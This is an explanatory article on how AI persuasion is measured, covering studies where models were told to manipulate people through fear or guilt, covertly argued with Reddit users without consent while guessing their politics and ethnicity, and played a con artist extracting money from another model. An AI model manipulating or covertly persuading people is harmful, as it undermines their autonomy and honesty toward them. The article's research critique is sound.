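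Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its safety framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an assessment of its most capable model at the time, still linked to the April 2025 version.

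In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investment and food supplements. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after either talking with the model for at least five turns or reading a set of cards. In two versions, the model had the same hidden goal, but only one version included instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt.

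The researchers also tested behaviour. Participants who had discussed a policy could agree to sign a petition or donate part of a bonus payment to a campaign group. Both the petition and the group were fictitious, but participants didn't know this when they decided.

Akbulut and colleagues analysed supporters and opponents separately. They checked whether belief became stronger among participants who were neutral or leaned towards the model's position, and whether those who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint of 50. Analysing the groups separately prevents a surplus of supporters from hiding the effect on opponents. However, the midpoint test counts an opponent who moves from 49 to 51 as persuaded but not one who moves from 5 to 45.

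On public policy, both versions of the model were better than the cards at strengthening beliefs and at getting people to agree to sign a petition. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, while the manipulative version changed more opponents' minds than the cards did. The cards also argued for one side, so these results compare the model with a written case rather than with no persuasion at all.

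Judgments of the messages matched their effects in one comparison but not in another. A model acting as judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of replies from the version of the tested model told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. On public policy, however, the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on participants. Someone who had only read the transcripts could easily have predicted a large difference. Participants did rate the model as less knowledgeable and less helpful when it discussed supplements, the subject on which it persuaded least, but with only three subject areas this match could be a coincidence.

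The study also suggests caution in applying results from one population to another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones. On policy and supplements, Indians were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice. Measuring only beliefs would therefore have ranked the countries differently from measuring only actions.

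### An experiment on people who ask for disagreement

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView itself. Unlike OpenAI, they let the original posters decide what was persuasive. *Can AI Change Your View?*, their extended abstract, describes how accounts run largely by AI replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

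- a generic reply, from models that saw only the post
- a personalised reply, from models that also had the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history
- a reply from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas

The outcome was whether the reply received a delta. Personalised replies received one 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, and replies from the specially trained model 9.0%. Human comments that replied directly to a post received one 2.7% of the time.

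A delta comes from the person whose view is in question, so it is better evidence of persuasion than a stranger's rating of the argument. The posters were not paid survey-takers and did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to please a researcher. But a delta does not show how much a view changed, since posters can award one for reconsidering a small part of their case.

The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison among the three kinds of AI reply, because the researchers did not randomly assign any posts to human writers. Another model picked each AI reply as the best of 16 drafts, whereas the human figure averages over everyone who replied directly, including people who put in little effort. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing the AI with experienced users who had earned at least 30 deltas, and personalised AI replies still had a higher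 success rate than 98% of them.

The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted. If none of those posts would have produced a delta, and deletions were spread evenly across the groups, the three AI rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%. These are still above the human rate, so deleted posts alone can't explain the gap.

The result is harder to apply to other people. People who post on r/ChangeMyView say they are willing to hear the other side, and the forum's rules require direct replies to challenge their view. They are therefore both open to persuasion and initially opposed to the message, and both traits would tend to raise the success rate above that of a typical reader. Some may also hold their opinions unusually firmly because they have defended them in public, which would lower it. The 18% figure describes posters who asked for counterarguments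 and kept their posts online, so it is not a good estimate of the share of Reddit users, let alone voters, who would change their minds after reading an AI's comment.

The finding that AI replies did better than human ones could apply more widely than the 18% figure, because both kinds of reply had the same willing audience. But a forum that rewards long, orderly rebuttals may suit language models particularly well, and someone who wants to hear from a neighbour or a colleague might respond quite differently to the same comment.

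The experiment also involved a serious ethical failure. Posters had not agreed to take part and did not know that they were arguing with a machine or that a model had guessed their ethnicity and politics. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, a researcher checked each comment for harmful content, and the team planned to tell the forum afterwards, but users still had no chance to refuse. The reported figures come from an extended abstract written while the experiment was still running, so they deserve less weight than results from a complete, peer-reviewed paper.

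### Models in place of people

Studies with human participants are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient if models could replace the participants. A model can act as a rater, scoring messages, or as a simulated participant, answering as a person would before and after a conversation.

The bias towards arguments that raters agree with is strong when the raters are models. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to score the persuasiveness of claims from 1 to 7. In one example, a model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Neither sentence contains an argument, and human raters gave both a 1. In the most extreme case, the average gap between harmful or false claims and their negations was 3.4 points. None of the four sets of instructions they tried removed the bias for such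 claims, even when the instructions told models to ignore whether they agreed.

Zahraei and colleagues tested whether the models were simply detecting true claims, since truth may well help a claim to persuade. They invented a man called Soriel Anvik and trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for the bare sentence "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6. A version trained on critical documents gave high scores to insults instead. Because Anvik does not exist, there was no truth about him to detect, so the training must have caused the change.

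The human comparison doesn't prove that people are free of the same bias. Almost anyone can see that a one-sentence assertion lacks evidence and deserves a 1, but a full argument about immigration leaves far more room for a rater's politics to affect the score. Most of the models in the published ranking are also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

The direction of this bias is a concern for safety testing. Developers train models to reject dangerous falsehoods, so a model rater will tend to score a false health claim as unpersuasive, even if many people would believe it. The test would then give the most reassuring results for the messages developers most need to worry about.

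Anthropic also tried to automate its 2024 test, but the models' scores matched the human results poorly. The company suggested that models may score their own arguments too highly or agree too readily with whatever they read. Some of the mismatch probably came from noise in the human results, because an average over only three readers is hard for any method to predict.

Some persuasion tests use simulated participants instead of people. OpenAI's o1 tests included a game in which one model played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. The released version of o1 obtained a payment in 27% of conversations, and 4% of the available money overall. These figures measure how easily GPT-4o gives money away in a game. Without a matching test on people, we can't use them to estimate the risk to humans.

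Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, ran a matching test. Real Americans, simulated copies of them (models given the real participants' characteristics) and wholly invented characters all received messages encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour, either from a chatbot or as fixed text. The abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants, but the three groups of 1,200 it lists add up to 3,600. After exclusions, 1,129 real people, 1,129 copies and 1,200 invented characters remained, or 3,458 in total.

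Among those who talked with a chatbot that did not personalise its messages, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points on a 100-point scale in real people, 5.0 in their simulated copies and 10.1 in the invented characters. Using real people's characteristics made the simulation more accurate, but the simulated change was still more than three times too large. Weighting the simulated group to match the population's age or politics would not remove this error, because the copies already had the same characteristics as the real participants and still responded differently.

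Simulations might still be useful if they exaggerated the effect of every persuasion strategy but ranked the strategies correctly. Doudkin and colleagues relied on this ranking when they used 15,000 simulated interactions to choose four strategies for their main study. In that study, however, the strategies that left invented characters with the strongest support for climate policies tended to leave real people with the weakest (a correlation of −0.91). With only four strategies, this correlation could easily be due to chance, so it does not establish that simulations rank strategies backwards, but it does not support using them to choose strategies either.

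## Recruiting participants who stand for the population

Simulated participants respond too differently from real people to replace them, so persuasion researchers still need to recruit people. They can take volunteers, or they can draw a probability sample by picking names or addresses at random and inviting those people. The people invited can still refuse.

### From paid volunteers to random addresses

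On an *opt-in panel* such as Prolific, researchers post a study with the payment offered and any entry requirements, and members who qualify can take it until the places run out. The sample represents people who wanted to earn money from surveys, were free at the time and preferred this study to the others on offer. Researchers usually cannot count refusals, because they cannot tell members who scrolled past the study from those who never saw it.

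Researchers can add *quotas*, which set how many women, pensioners or members of each ethnic group may take part, so that the sample matches the census. But quotas only correct for the characteristics they cover. Suppose 60% of a panel's members trust AI, compared with 40% of the population, and the gap is the same in every age group. Age quotas would leave the gap at 20 percentage points. If trusting people move by 5 points and others by 2, the study will still overstate the population effect by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points.

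Researchers who recruit a *probability panel* by post start with a list of nearly every home address in the country. They draw addresses at random and write to ask an adult in each household to answer surveys regularly. Every adult at a listed address has a known chance of being invited, including people who would never look for paid surveys. Some panels lend a tablet to people who have no internet access.

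Most people who are invited will not join, though. If, hypothetically, one in ten joins and half of those members complete a particular survey, the data cover 5% of the people invited. The other 95% probably include many who dislike surveys, and perhaps many who distrust AI. Unlike with an opt-in panel, the researchers know how many people they invited and where those people live, so they can see which areas responded least.

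Advertisements on websites and social media can reach people who belong to no panel. However, the platform controls who sees them and often favours people who are likely to click, and those people then choose whether to respond. An advertisement for a chat with an AI will mostly attract people who like the idea, so this method is better for testing take-up than for recruiting a sample that represents a country.

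A *deliberative poll*, a method that *DeliberationBench* says the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, takes much more of people's time. Organisers draw a random, representative sample of citizens and ask for their views on a set of policies. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question competing experts and give their views again. The four American polls that *DeliberationBench* uses had between 393 and 962 participants. Random selection brings in people who would not have volunteered, but those willing to spend that long discussing policy are probably more interested in politics than average.

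### Whom the large AI studies recruited

Hackenburg and colleagues used Prolific to recruit participants for their British experiments, which tested 19 models. A correction in February 2026 clarified that the 76,977 responses came from 42,357 people. Neither number measures how well the sample represents Britain. A bigger sample from the same panel would estimate more precisely how Prolific members respond, but it wouldn't reduce any difference between them and everyone else.

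*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, and its audience also came from Prolific. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In three of the four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with a person or an AI, without being told which.

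The AI moved participants by about 12.9 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters moved participants by 8.3 points, the canvassers by 6.9 and a group of ordinary Prolific members by 4.7. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

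Hackenburg and colleagues took more care to represent the population among the persuaders than among their audience. The ordinary Prolific members who acted as persuaders were a UK-representative sample. The audience were adult Prolific members who spoke fluent English and passed an engagement test graded by GPT-4. The researchers acknowledge that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently.

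Two American experiments from May 2024 relied more on quotas. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used the survey company CloudResearch to recruit 1,862 people for a study about immigration and 1,819 for one about schools. The samples roughly matched the US census on gender, age, and race or ethnicity, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats and fewer independents. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position in a single message or a six-turn conversation, and most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points on a 100-point scale.

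| Study | Source of participants | Similarity to the population | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models | Prolific, UK | Convenience sample | 42,357 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | Prolific | Convenience sample | 6,923 |
| Argyle and colleagues | CloudResearch, US | Roughly matched on gender, age, and race or ethnicity | 1,862 and 1,819 |
| *DeliberationBench* | Prolific, US | Reasonably close on gender, age and ethnicity | 4,088 |

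The American effects are smaller, but we can't tell whether that is because the quotas removed a bias, since the experiments also differed in other ways. The British ones used different models, longer conversations and other topics, and many Americans have firm opinions on immigration. The American participants also all opposed the message, and opponents usually move further than supporters.

*DeliberationBench* bases its measure of desirable influence on deliberative polls with random samples, but the 4,088 people who talked with AI models came from Prolific. Across 65 policy proposals, the AI conversations tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. However, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale in the polls and did not shrink after the AI conversations.

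The researchers suggest that chatbots may be more likely than other people to tell users what they want to hear. Differences between the samples could also be a cause, since people who attend a deliberative poll may be more willing to compromise with the other side than people doing paid surveys. The polls also took place several years earlier, between 2019 and 2023. Researchers could separate the effect of the AI from that of the sample by randomly assigning some of the people selected for a future deliberative poll to talk with an AI instead.

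### A large volunteer sample or a small random one

Cost is the main reason so many researchers use volunteers. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* that samples of the whole population are expensive, so much research relies on students and online volunteers. Argyle and colleagues paid $3 per person, or about $11,000 for both experiments before any company fees. In the comparison with experts, participants earned about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical 14-minute conversation.

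For a fixed budget, the cheaper sample can even give the more accurate estimate. Suppose a researcher can afford either 4,000 volunteers or 500 people from a probability panel, and would put half of either sample in a control group. Suppose also that answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for people's first answers. The standard error of the effect is √(4 × 20² / *n*), where *n* is the number of participants, so it is 0.63 points for the volunteers and 1.79 points for the probability panel.

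The typical total error combines the standard error with any bias. If volunteers overstate the population effect by 1 point, their total error is √(0.63² + 1²), or about 1.2 points, which is still less than the small random sample's 1.79. If they overstate it by 3 points, their total error is about 3.1 points, and the random sample is much more accurate. The two samples are equally accurate when the volunteers' bias is about 1.7 points. These comparisons assume that the probability panel has no bias, which is generous given how many people decline to join one.

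A published confidence interval reflects only the standard error. With a bias of 3 points, the volunteer study's interval would extend about 1.2 points either side of its estimate and would usually miss the true population effect.

### When volunteers respond like everyone else

Several large comparisons suggest that the bias is often small. Mullinix and colleagues compared 20 experiments run on both national probability samples and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money, and found a correlation of 0.75 between the two sets of effects. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, examined 27 experiments with 101,745 responses. The original experiments used nationally representative samples and the repeats used online volunteers, and the results again agreed closely.

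Volunteers differ from the general population in many ways, so this agreement needs explaining. A message may move nearly everyone by a similar amount, in which case it hardly matters who takes part. Or people may respond differently, but for reasons unrelated to whether they join online studies. Coppock and colleagues found that effects mostly varied little between subgroups, which supports the first explanation.

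The agreement is weaker when researchers have reason to expect groups to respond differently. The political scientists Yanna Krupnikov and Adam Levine chose experiments whose effects they expected to vary between groups, and found a correlation of only 0.41 between results from Mechanical Turk and those from a sample supplied by the polling company YouGov.

Correlation is also not quite the right measure of exaggeration. If three messages moved the national sample by 1, 2 and 3 points and moved volunteers by 2, 4 and 6, the correlation would be 1, yet every volunteer estimate would be double the population effect. Conversely, even if volunteers and the public respond identically, chance differences between two small experiments will keep the correlation below 1, so 0.75 may understate how well the true effects match. To detect exaggeration, researchers need to compare the average sizes of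 the effects as well as their order.

A good correlation between effects on volunteers and effects on the population may be enough to compare two messages, so a campaign can probably use volunteers to test which of its leaflets works better. But a government that wants to know how many points an AI could move the public needs an accurate estimate of the effect's size.

### Whether this holds for a conversation with an AI

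Most survey experiments show people a few paragraphs or change the wording of a question. A conversation with an AI lasts much longer, depends on what the participant types, and involves a source that some people trust and others don't. Trust in AI was among the characteristics linked to larger effects in Lin and colleagues' election experiments, so it is less safe to assume that everyone responds alike in AI persuasion studies.

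People who earn money online are probably more comfortable with chatbots than the public is. That alone need not bias a study, because familiarity with AI did not consistently matter in the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues, although trust in AI did.

The conspiracy experiments also allow a rough estimate of the bias from an imbalance in trust. Belief fell by about 14 points on average, but by about 9.8 among people with minimal trust in AI. If the population had 20 percentage points more of these distrustful people than the sample did, the sample would overstate the effect by roughly 0.2 × 4.2, or 0.8 points, which is about 6% of the total. Trust would have to differ enormously between the panel and the public to account for most of the effect, unless distrustful people outside the panel respond very differently from those in it.

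Studies with sympathetic raters might overstate effects on the whole population, because a single trust rating leaves out much of what people think about an AI. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read transcripts from the conspiracy experiments and found participants who dismissed the chatbot as gullible or naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues point out that most experiments of this kind do not measure such views beforehand. A general question about trust in AI would miss them, because someone who thinks a chatbot believes whatever governments tell it might still trust it completely to write a recipe.

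How AI persuades is another reason for caution. In the comparison with experts, the AI averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and message length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The researchers think this volume of information largely explains the unrestricted AI's success.

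Prolific members are an unusually good audience for long messages full of facts because they are used to reading on a screen, and those in this study were paid to read and had passed the engagement test. If people outside the panel skim or give up on long replies, the AI's effect on the whole population would be lower than 12.9 points, while the debaters' short messages might lose less of their effect. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by comparing long and short AI messages in a sample that includes people who read little.

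Hackenburg and colleagues had also chosen the AI's approach using this kind of audience. In earlier experiments, they tested eight sets of instructions on Prolific members. Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. The comparison with experts then used these instructions. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would persuade. Using it increased the effect of two open models by 2.3 points on average.

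An approach chosen because it works best on panel members may not work best on everyone. The human persuaders also adapted to the panel to some extent, since the debaters had about five practice conversations each, partly to get used to how Prolific participants respond. A real campaign could adjust its AI to its own audience in the same way, so the reported figures are not necessarily higher than a well-prepared campaign could achieve.

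Participants' knowledge may bias the result in the other direction. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. If panel members are better informed than the public, a representative sample would show a larger advantage.

The finding that the AI beat the humans looks more certain than the exact size of its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 groups based on 14 characteristics, such as demographics and politics. The AI had a statistically significant advantage in 45 of the groups, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Weighting the groups differently could change the average advantage but could hardly reverse it. This is consistent with Argyle and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 sometimes persuaded one group more than another, but that the differences between its strategies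 within a group were generally not significant.

Results vary a lot between studies. A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but chance could not explain about 76% of the variation between its twelve estimates. None of the twelve came from a probability sample, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether recruitment contributed. Differences between models, topics and types of conversation probably explain much of the variation.

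A direct test would give the same AI conversation to an opt-in panel and a probability panel in the same month. With the standard deviation of 20 points assumed earlier, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between the two effects. A smaller study could still rule out a very large bias. Researchers would also need to repeat the test every few years, because a panel that represented the public's attitudes in 2024 could stop doing so. For example, if politicians keep attacking chatbots as politically biased, trust in chatbots may come to depend on party.

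### Inattentive participants

Participants who click through a survey without reading it usually make a message look less persuasive. If 20% of participants ignore the message and would give the same answers in either group, while the other 80% move by 10 points, the measured effect is 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. People who answer at random also reduce the measured effect, since their average answer is the same whether or not they received the message.

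Participants who agree with everything also cause little trouble. On the British attitude scale, which reverses one of its three questions, someone who always answers 100 scores (100 + 0 + 100) / 3, or about 67, both before and after the conversation, and so adds nothing to the effect.

Researchers can remove inattentive people with a test before the conversation. This raises the measured effect towards the effect on people who read carefully, but it can also make the sample less representative, because the people most willing to concentrate on a survey are not typical. Plenty of people in the population write badly, read slowly or would do the survey on a phone with children in the room, and they may fail the test. Argyle and colleagues wanted both a representative sample and attentive participants, and chose CloudResearch after consulting a systematic comparison of online survey suppliers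 by Stagnaro and colleagues.

A more serious worry is that attentive participants might try to please the researchers by reporting a change they don't feel, which would make the AI look more persuasive than it is. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after they had discussed a policy, to see whether the effects lasted. About 69% responded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

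The researchers argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but it applies much less to the other 11, which could have been real persuasion that faded or polite answers that participants had no reason to repeat.

### People who take part again and again

Many participants return for more conversations. In the three policy experiments with expert persuaders, 4,055 people had 16,088 conversations, an average of about four each. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this in their analysis by including each person's usual level of agreement and number of previous conversations.

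People who take part repeatedly also have more influence on the average. Suppose one participant enjoys the conversations, has six of them and moves by 12 points each time, while another has one and moves by 5 points. The average per conversation is (6 × 12 + 5) / 7 = 11 points, but the average per person is 8.5. If the people who return are the easiest to persuade, averaging over conversations overstates the effect even on the panel.

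Experience could instead make people harder to persuade, because they learn to recognise the AI's style or notice that every partner is trying to change their mind. The simplest check is to analyse only each person's first conversation. When the researchers did this, the AI was still more persuasive than the humans. The same check on the AI's total effect would be more useful for estimating its effect on the public.

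### Answers written by AI

Some participants in online surveys may use AI to write their answers or complete the whole survey, and this risk is growing. If the AI picks answers without taking the conversation into account, the message will look less persuasive than it really is, as happens with inattentive people. The message will look more persuasive than it really is if the AI reads the arguments and reports a change of mind.

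The experiment by Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes gives an idea of how large the second error could be. Their chatbot moved real people's support for climate policies by 1.4 points and moved simulated copies of them by 5.0. If a tenth of the answers in a survey came from AI that responded like these copies, the measured effect would be 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 1.8 points, about a quarter too high. If the AI responded like the study's wholly invented characters, who moved by 10.1 points, the measured effect would be 2.3 points, more than 60% too high. These figures are only illustrations, because an AI that a participant uses to finish surveys quickly might respond quite differently from these simulations.

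Quotas don't keep out programs posing as people, since a program can claim to be a 70-year-old woman as easily as a student. Argyle and colleagues required participants to pass a reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. In the comparison with experts, the researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone to prevent participants from pasting in AI-generated text. A person could still retype a chatbot's words, and a program that controls the keyboard could type them directly. A sample recruited by post is somewhat better protected, because each account belongs to a household the researchers chose, so nobody can create a thousand accounts to collect more fees, though a real panel member can still use an AI to answer the survey.

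### Keeping track of who leaves

Researchers who can't afford a probability sample can still learn a lot about the people who decline to take part. They can invite people to a study of current issues without mentioning AI, ask about their trust in AI among other things, and only then offer the conversation with the AI. Those who object to AI can still refuse, but the researchers will already have recorded their attitudes.

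Suppose 1,000 people answer the opening questions, with an average trust in AI of 45 out of 100. The researchers then explain that the next part involves a chatbot, and 600 people continue. Those 600 have an average trust of 52, so the 400 who refused averaged 34.5. If the invitation had mentioned AI from the start, many of the 400 would never have begun the survey, and the researchers couldn't have counted them. The 600 are therefore not a fair sample even of the people who replied, although these figures can't tell us how the 400 would have responded to the chatbot.

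Researchers should ask participants how much they trust AI well before the conversation, because a pleasant or irritating chat could change their answers. A permanent panel makes this easier, since researchers can ask in one survey and offer the conversation in another, months later.

Researchers can also hide whether the partner is a person or an AI, as in the comparison with experts. People who dislike chatbots are then less likely to leave early, and their distrust affects the result only if they guess that the partner is an AI. The estimate applies to an AI that does not identify itself, although in the British disclosure experiment, telling participants that they were talking to an AI made practically no difference. Ethics committees may reasonably want participants to know in advance that their partner could be an AI, and this warning would bring back some of the selection.

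Studies need to count drop-out after random assignment separately for each group. In the comparison with experts, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants left each experiment after being matched with a partner but before giving a final answer. In two of the four experiments, fewer people left the AI and control groups than the groups with human persuaders, so the groups might no longer have been comparable.

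To check, the researchers calculated *Lee bounds*, which show how far unequal drop-out could have changed the result. The method assumes that everyone who would have finished with a human would also have finished with the AI. Suppose 97% of the AI group finish and 94% of the human group do. Then 3 / 97, or about 3%, of those who finished with the AI would have dropped out if assigned to a human. Nobody knows who they are, so the researchers remove the 3% with the highest final support for the policy and recalculate the AI's advantage to get the lowest plausible figure. Removing the 3% with the lowest support instead gives the highest plausible figure.

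Even the lower bounds on the AI's advantage over experts stayed above zero. The bounds cover only people who entered the study and reached a partner, so they can't correct for people who ignored the invitation.

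## People who choose to talk with an AI and people who are assigned to

A study with a perfectly representative sample of the country could still mislead, because the researchers decide who talks with the AI. Participants who would have closed the chat window at home have the conversation anyway because it is part of a paid task. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that much of the research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under this kind of enforced exposure.

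Medical researchers have the same problem. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019) explain in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* that a treatment with no average effect in a trial may greatly help the patients who would choose to take it. Persuasion could work the other way round. Knox and colleagues suggest that partisan news might sway the people least likely to watch it and hardly affect its regular viewers.

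### Choosers and decliners

The *effect among choosers* is the average change a conversation causes in people who would choose to have it. The *effect among decliners* is the average change it would cause in people who would refuse. If a share *a* of the population would choose the conversation, the population effect is the average of the two, weighted by *a* and 1 − *a*. When *a* is small, the effect among decliners gets almost all the weight, so a representative study that assigns people to the conversation mostly measures its effect on people who would have refused it.

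A party that plans to put a chatbot on its website needs to know how it affects people who choose to use it, because nobody else will. Campaigns usually measure the effect on people assigned to see a message. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, describes how Future Forward, a group supporting Kamala Harris, tested more than 4,000 advertisements in 2024. For each one, it recruited about a thousand people, showed the advertisement to some of them and compared their answers with those of the rest. Srinivasan argues that a campaign should care more about how an advertisement affects people who are likely to sit through it.

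The effect on people who decline to talk with an AI matters if they may lose the chance to refuse. A company could build a persuasive AI into a service its customers can't avoid, or hide that it is trying to persuade them. A regulator worried about this would learn little from a study of people who sought out the conversation.

### A third group that can refuse

In an ordinary experiment, researchers can't tell who would have chosen to talk with the AI and who would have declined, because participants have no choice. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed randomly dividing participants into three groups. One group has no conversation, another has to have it, and the third can choose. The table shows invented results on a 0–100 scale of support for a policy, where 15% of the third group choose the conversation.

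| Group | Choosers (15%) | Decliners (85%) | Average support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No conversation | No conversation | 50.0 |
| Assigned conversation | Conversation | Conversation | 53.0 |
| Free choice | Conversation | No conversation | 50.6 |

Because the assignment is random, each group contains about the same mix of choosers and decliners. The free-choice and control groups differ only in what the choosers did, so the 0.6-point gap between them comes entirely from 15% of the people. The assigned-conversation and free-choice groups differ only in what the decliners did. This gives

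effect among choosers = (free choice − control) / a = (50.6 − 50) / 0.15 = 4.0 points

effect among decliners = (assigned conversation − free choice) / (1 − a) = (53 − 50.6) / 0.85 ≈ 2.8 points

Weighted by group size, the two effects average to the 3 points that an ordinary experiment would find (0.15 × 4.0 + 0.85 × 2.8 ≈ 3.0). That experiment would understate by a quarter the conversation's effect on the people who would choose to have it. The 0.6 points is also useful because it is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of offering people the conversation and leaving them free to refuse it.

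Comparing choosers with decliners inside the free-choice group, without using the other two groups, can misstate the conversation's effect because choosers may have had different opinions to begin with. If choosers would have averaged 60 without any conversation, decliners would have averaged about 48.2. After the conversation, choosers would average 64, so the comparison would show a gap of nearly 16 points even though the conversation had moved them by only 4.

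The three-group design needs a great many participants. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 0.9 points. Dividing by 0.85 hardly changes that, but dividing by 0.15 raises it to 6 points, so the estimate of 4.0 for choosers would be too imprecise to be useful. Reducing that standard error to 1 point would take about 36,000 people in each of the two groups.

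Gaines and Kuklinski's own data have this problem, even though about a third of the participants seem to have chosen the treatment. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the documentation for a software package, gives estimates for Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama. The average effect is −5.6 points with a standard error of 5.1, and the effect among those who chose the treatment is −9.5 points with a standard error of 13.1.

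Researchers who only want to know the effect on people who choose to talk with an AI can run a cheaper study by offering the conversation to everyone, then randomly giving it to half of those who accept. If 15% accept, offering it to about 6,700 people would produce 1,000 acceptances and a standard error of about 1.3 points. This design doesn't measure the effect on people who decline, and those who accept but don't get the conversation may be annoyed.

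### When choosing changes the response

The formulas assume that choosing does not itself change the outcome. People who choose the conversation must respond as they would have if assigned to it, and people who decline it must answer as they would have in the control group.

Neither is certain. Someone who has asked for a conversation may be more open to it, while someone who is assigned one may resist. If choosing made the conversation 1 point more persuasive, the free-choice average in the example would be 50.75. The estimate for choosers would rise to 5.0, which is the figure a campaign wants, since its voters would also be choosing. But the estimate for decliners would fall from 2.8 to 2.6, even though the conversation's effect on them had not changed.

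A reaction among decliners could bias the estimate more. If the offer irritated them slightly and lowered their support by 0.2 points, the free-choice average would fall by 0.17. Dividing that fall by 0.15, the share who accepted, gives a drop of about 1.1 points in the estimate for choosers, from 4.0 to 2.9. When few people accept, a tiny effect of refusing can be mistaken for a large change in the effect of the conversation.

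### Asking for preferences first

Knox and colleagues add a question at the start that asks participants which option they would choose. Participants then answer unrelated questions, so that their first answer is less likely to influence what they do next. The researchers randomly place them in one of two groups, where they either have to take a randomly assigned option or can choose freely. People may not choose what they said they would, so the researchers record both the stated preference and, in the free-choice group, the actual choice.

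When there are only two options, the formulas above give an answer and researchers don't need the extra question, but subtraction no longer works with three or more. For example, 15% of people might choose to talk with an AI, 25% with a human canvasser and 60% with neither. To find the AI's effect on the 15% who would choose it, researchers need to know how many of them would have supported the policy without any conversation.

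Suppose that 50% of people assigned to neither conversation support the policy, as do 48% of those who freely choose neither. Out of every 100 people, the 60 who would choose neither include about 29 supporters, which leaves about 21 among the other 40. Those 21 could all be among the 25 people who prefer the canvasser, or they could include all 15 who prefer the AI. Support among AI choosers could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

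Stated preferences narrow this range. Suppose that of 100 people who said they would choose the AI, 80 do so when offered the choice, 5 choose the canvasser and 15 choose neither. With the same support rates, the 15 include about 7 supporters, leaving 43 among the other 85. At most 5 of those 43 choose the canvasser, so between 38 and 43 of the 80 who choose the AI must be supporters, or roughly 47% to 54%. The researchers repeat this for people who stated other preferences and take a weighted average. These limits, called *bounds*, require no assumption about why people's choices differ from what they said.

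A simpler method is to assume that people would choose what they said they wanted, and to compare the assigned groups among people with the same stated preference. This gives a single figure, but it is wrong if people who change their minds respond differently from people who don't. Knox and colleagues also offer a compromise, in which researchers set a plausible limit on that difference and see how far the bounds shrink.

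### What happened to people who would not have watched

Knox and colleagues tried the design on partisan television in June 2014, with 3,023 American adults recruited through a survey company. The options were a clip from Rachel Maddow's programme on left-leaning MSNBC, a clip from Bill O'Reilly's on right-leaning Fox News, and two entertainment programmes, one about cooking and one about dirty jobs. Both political clips covered energy policy.

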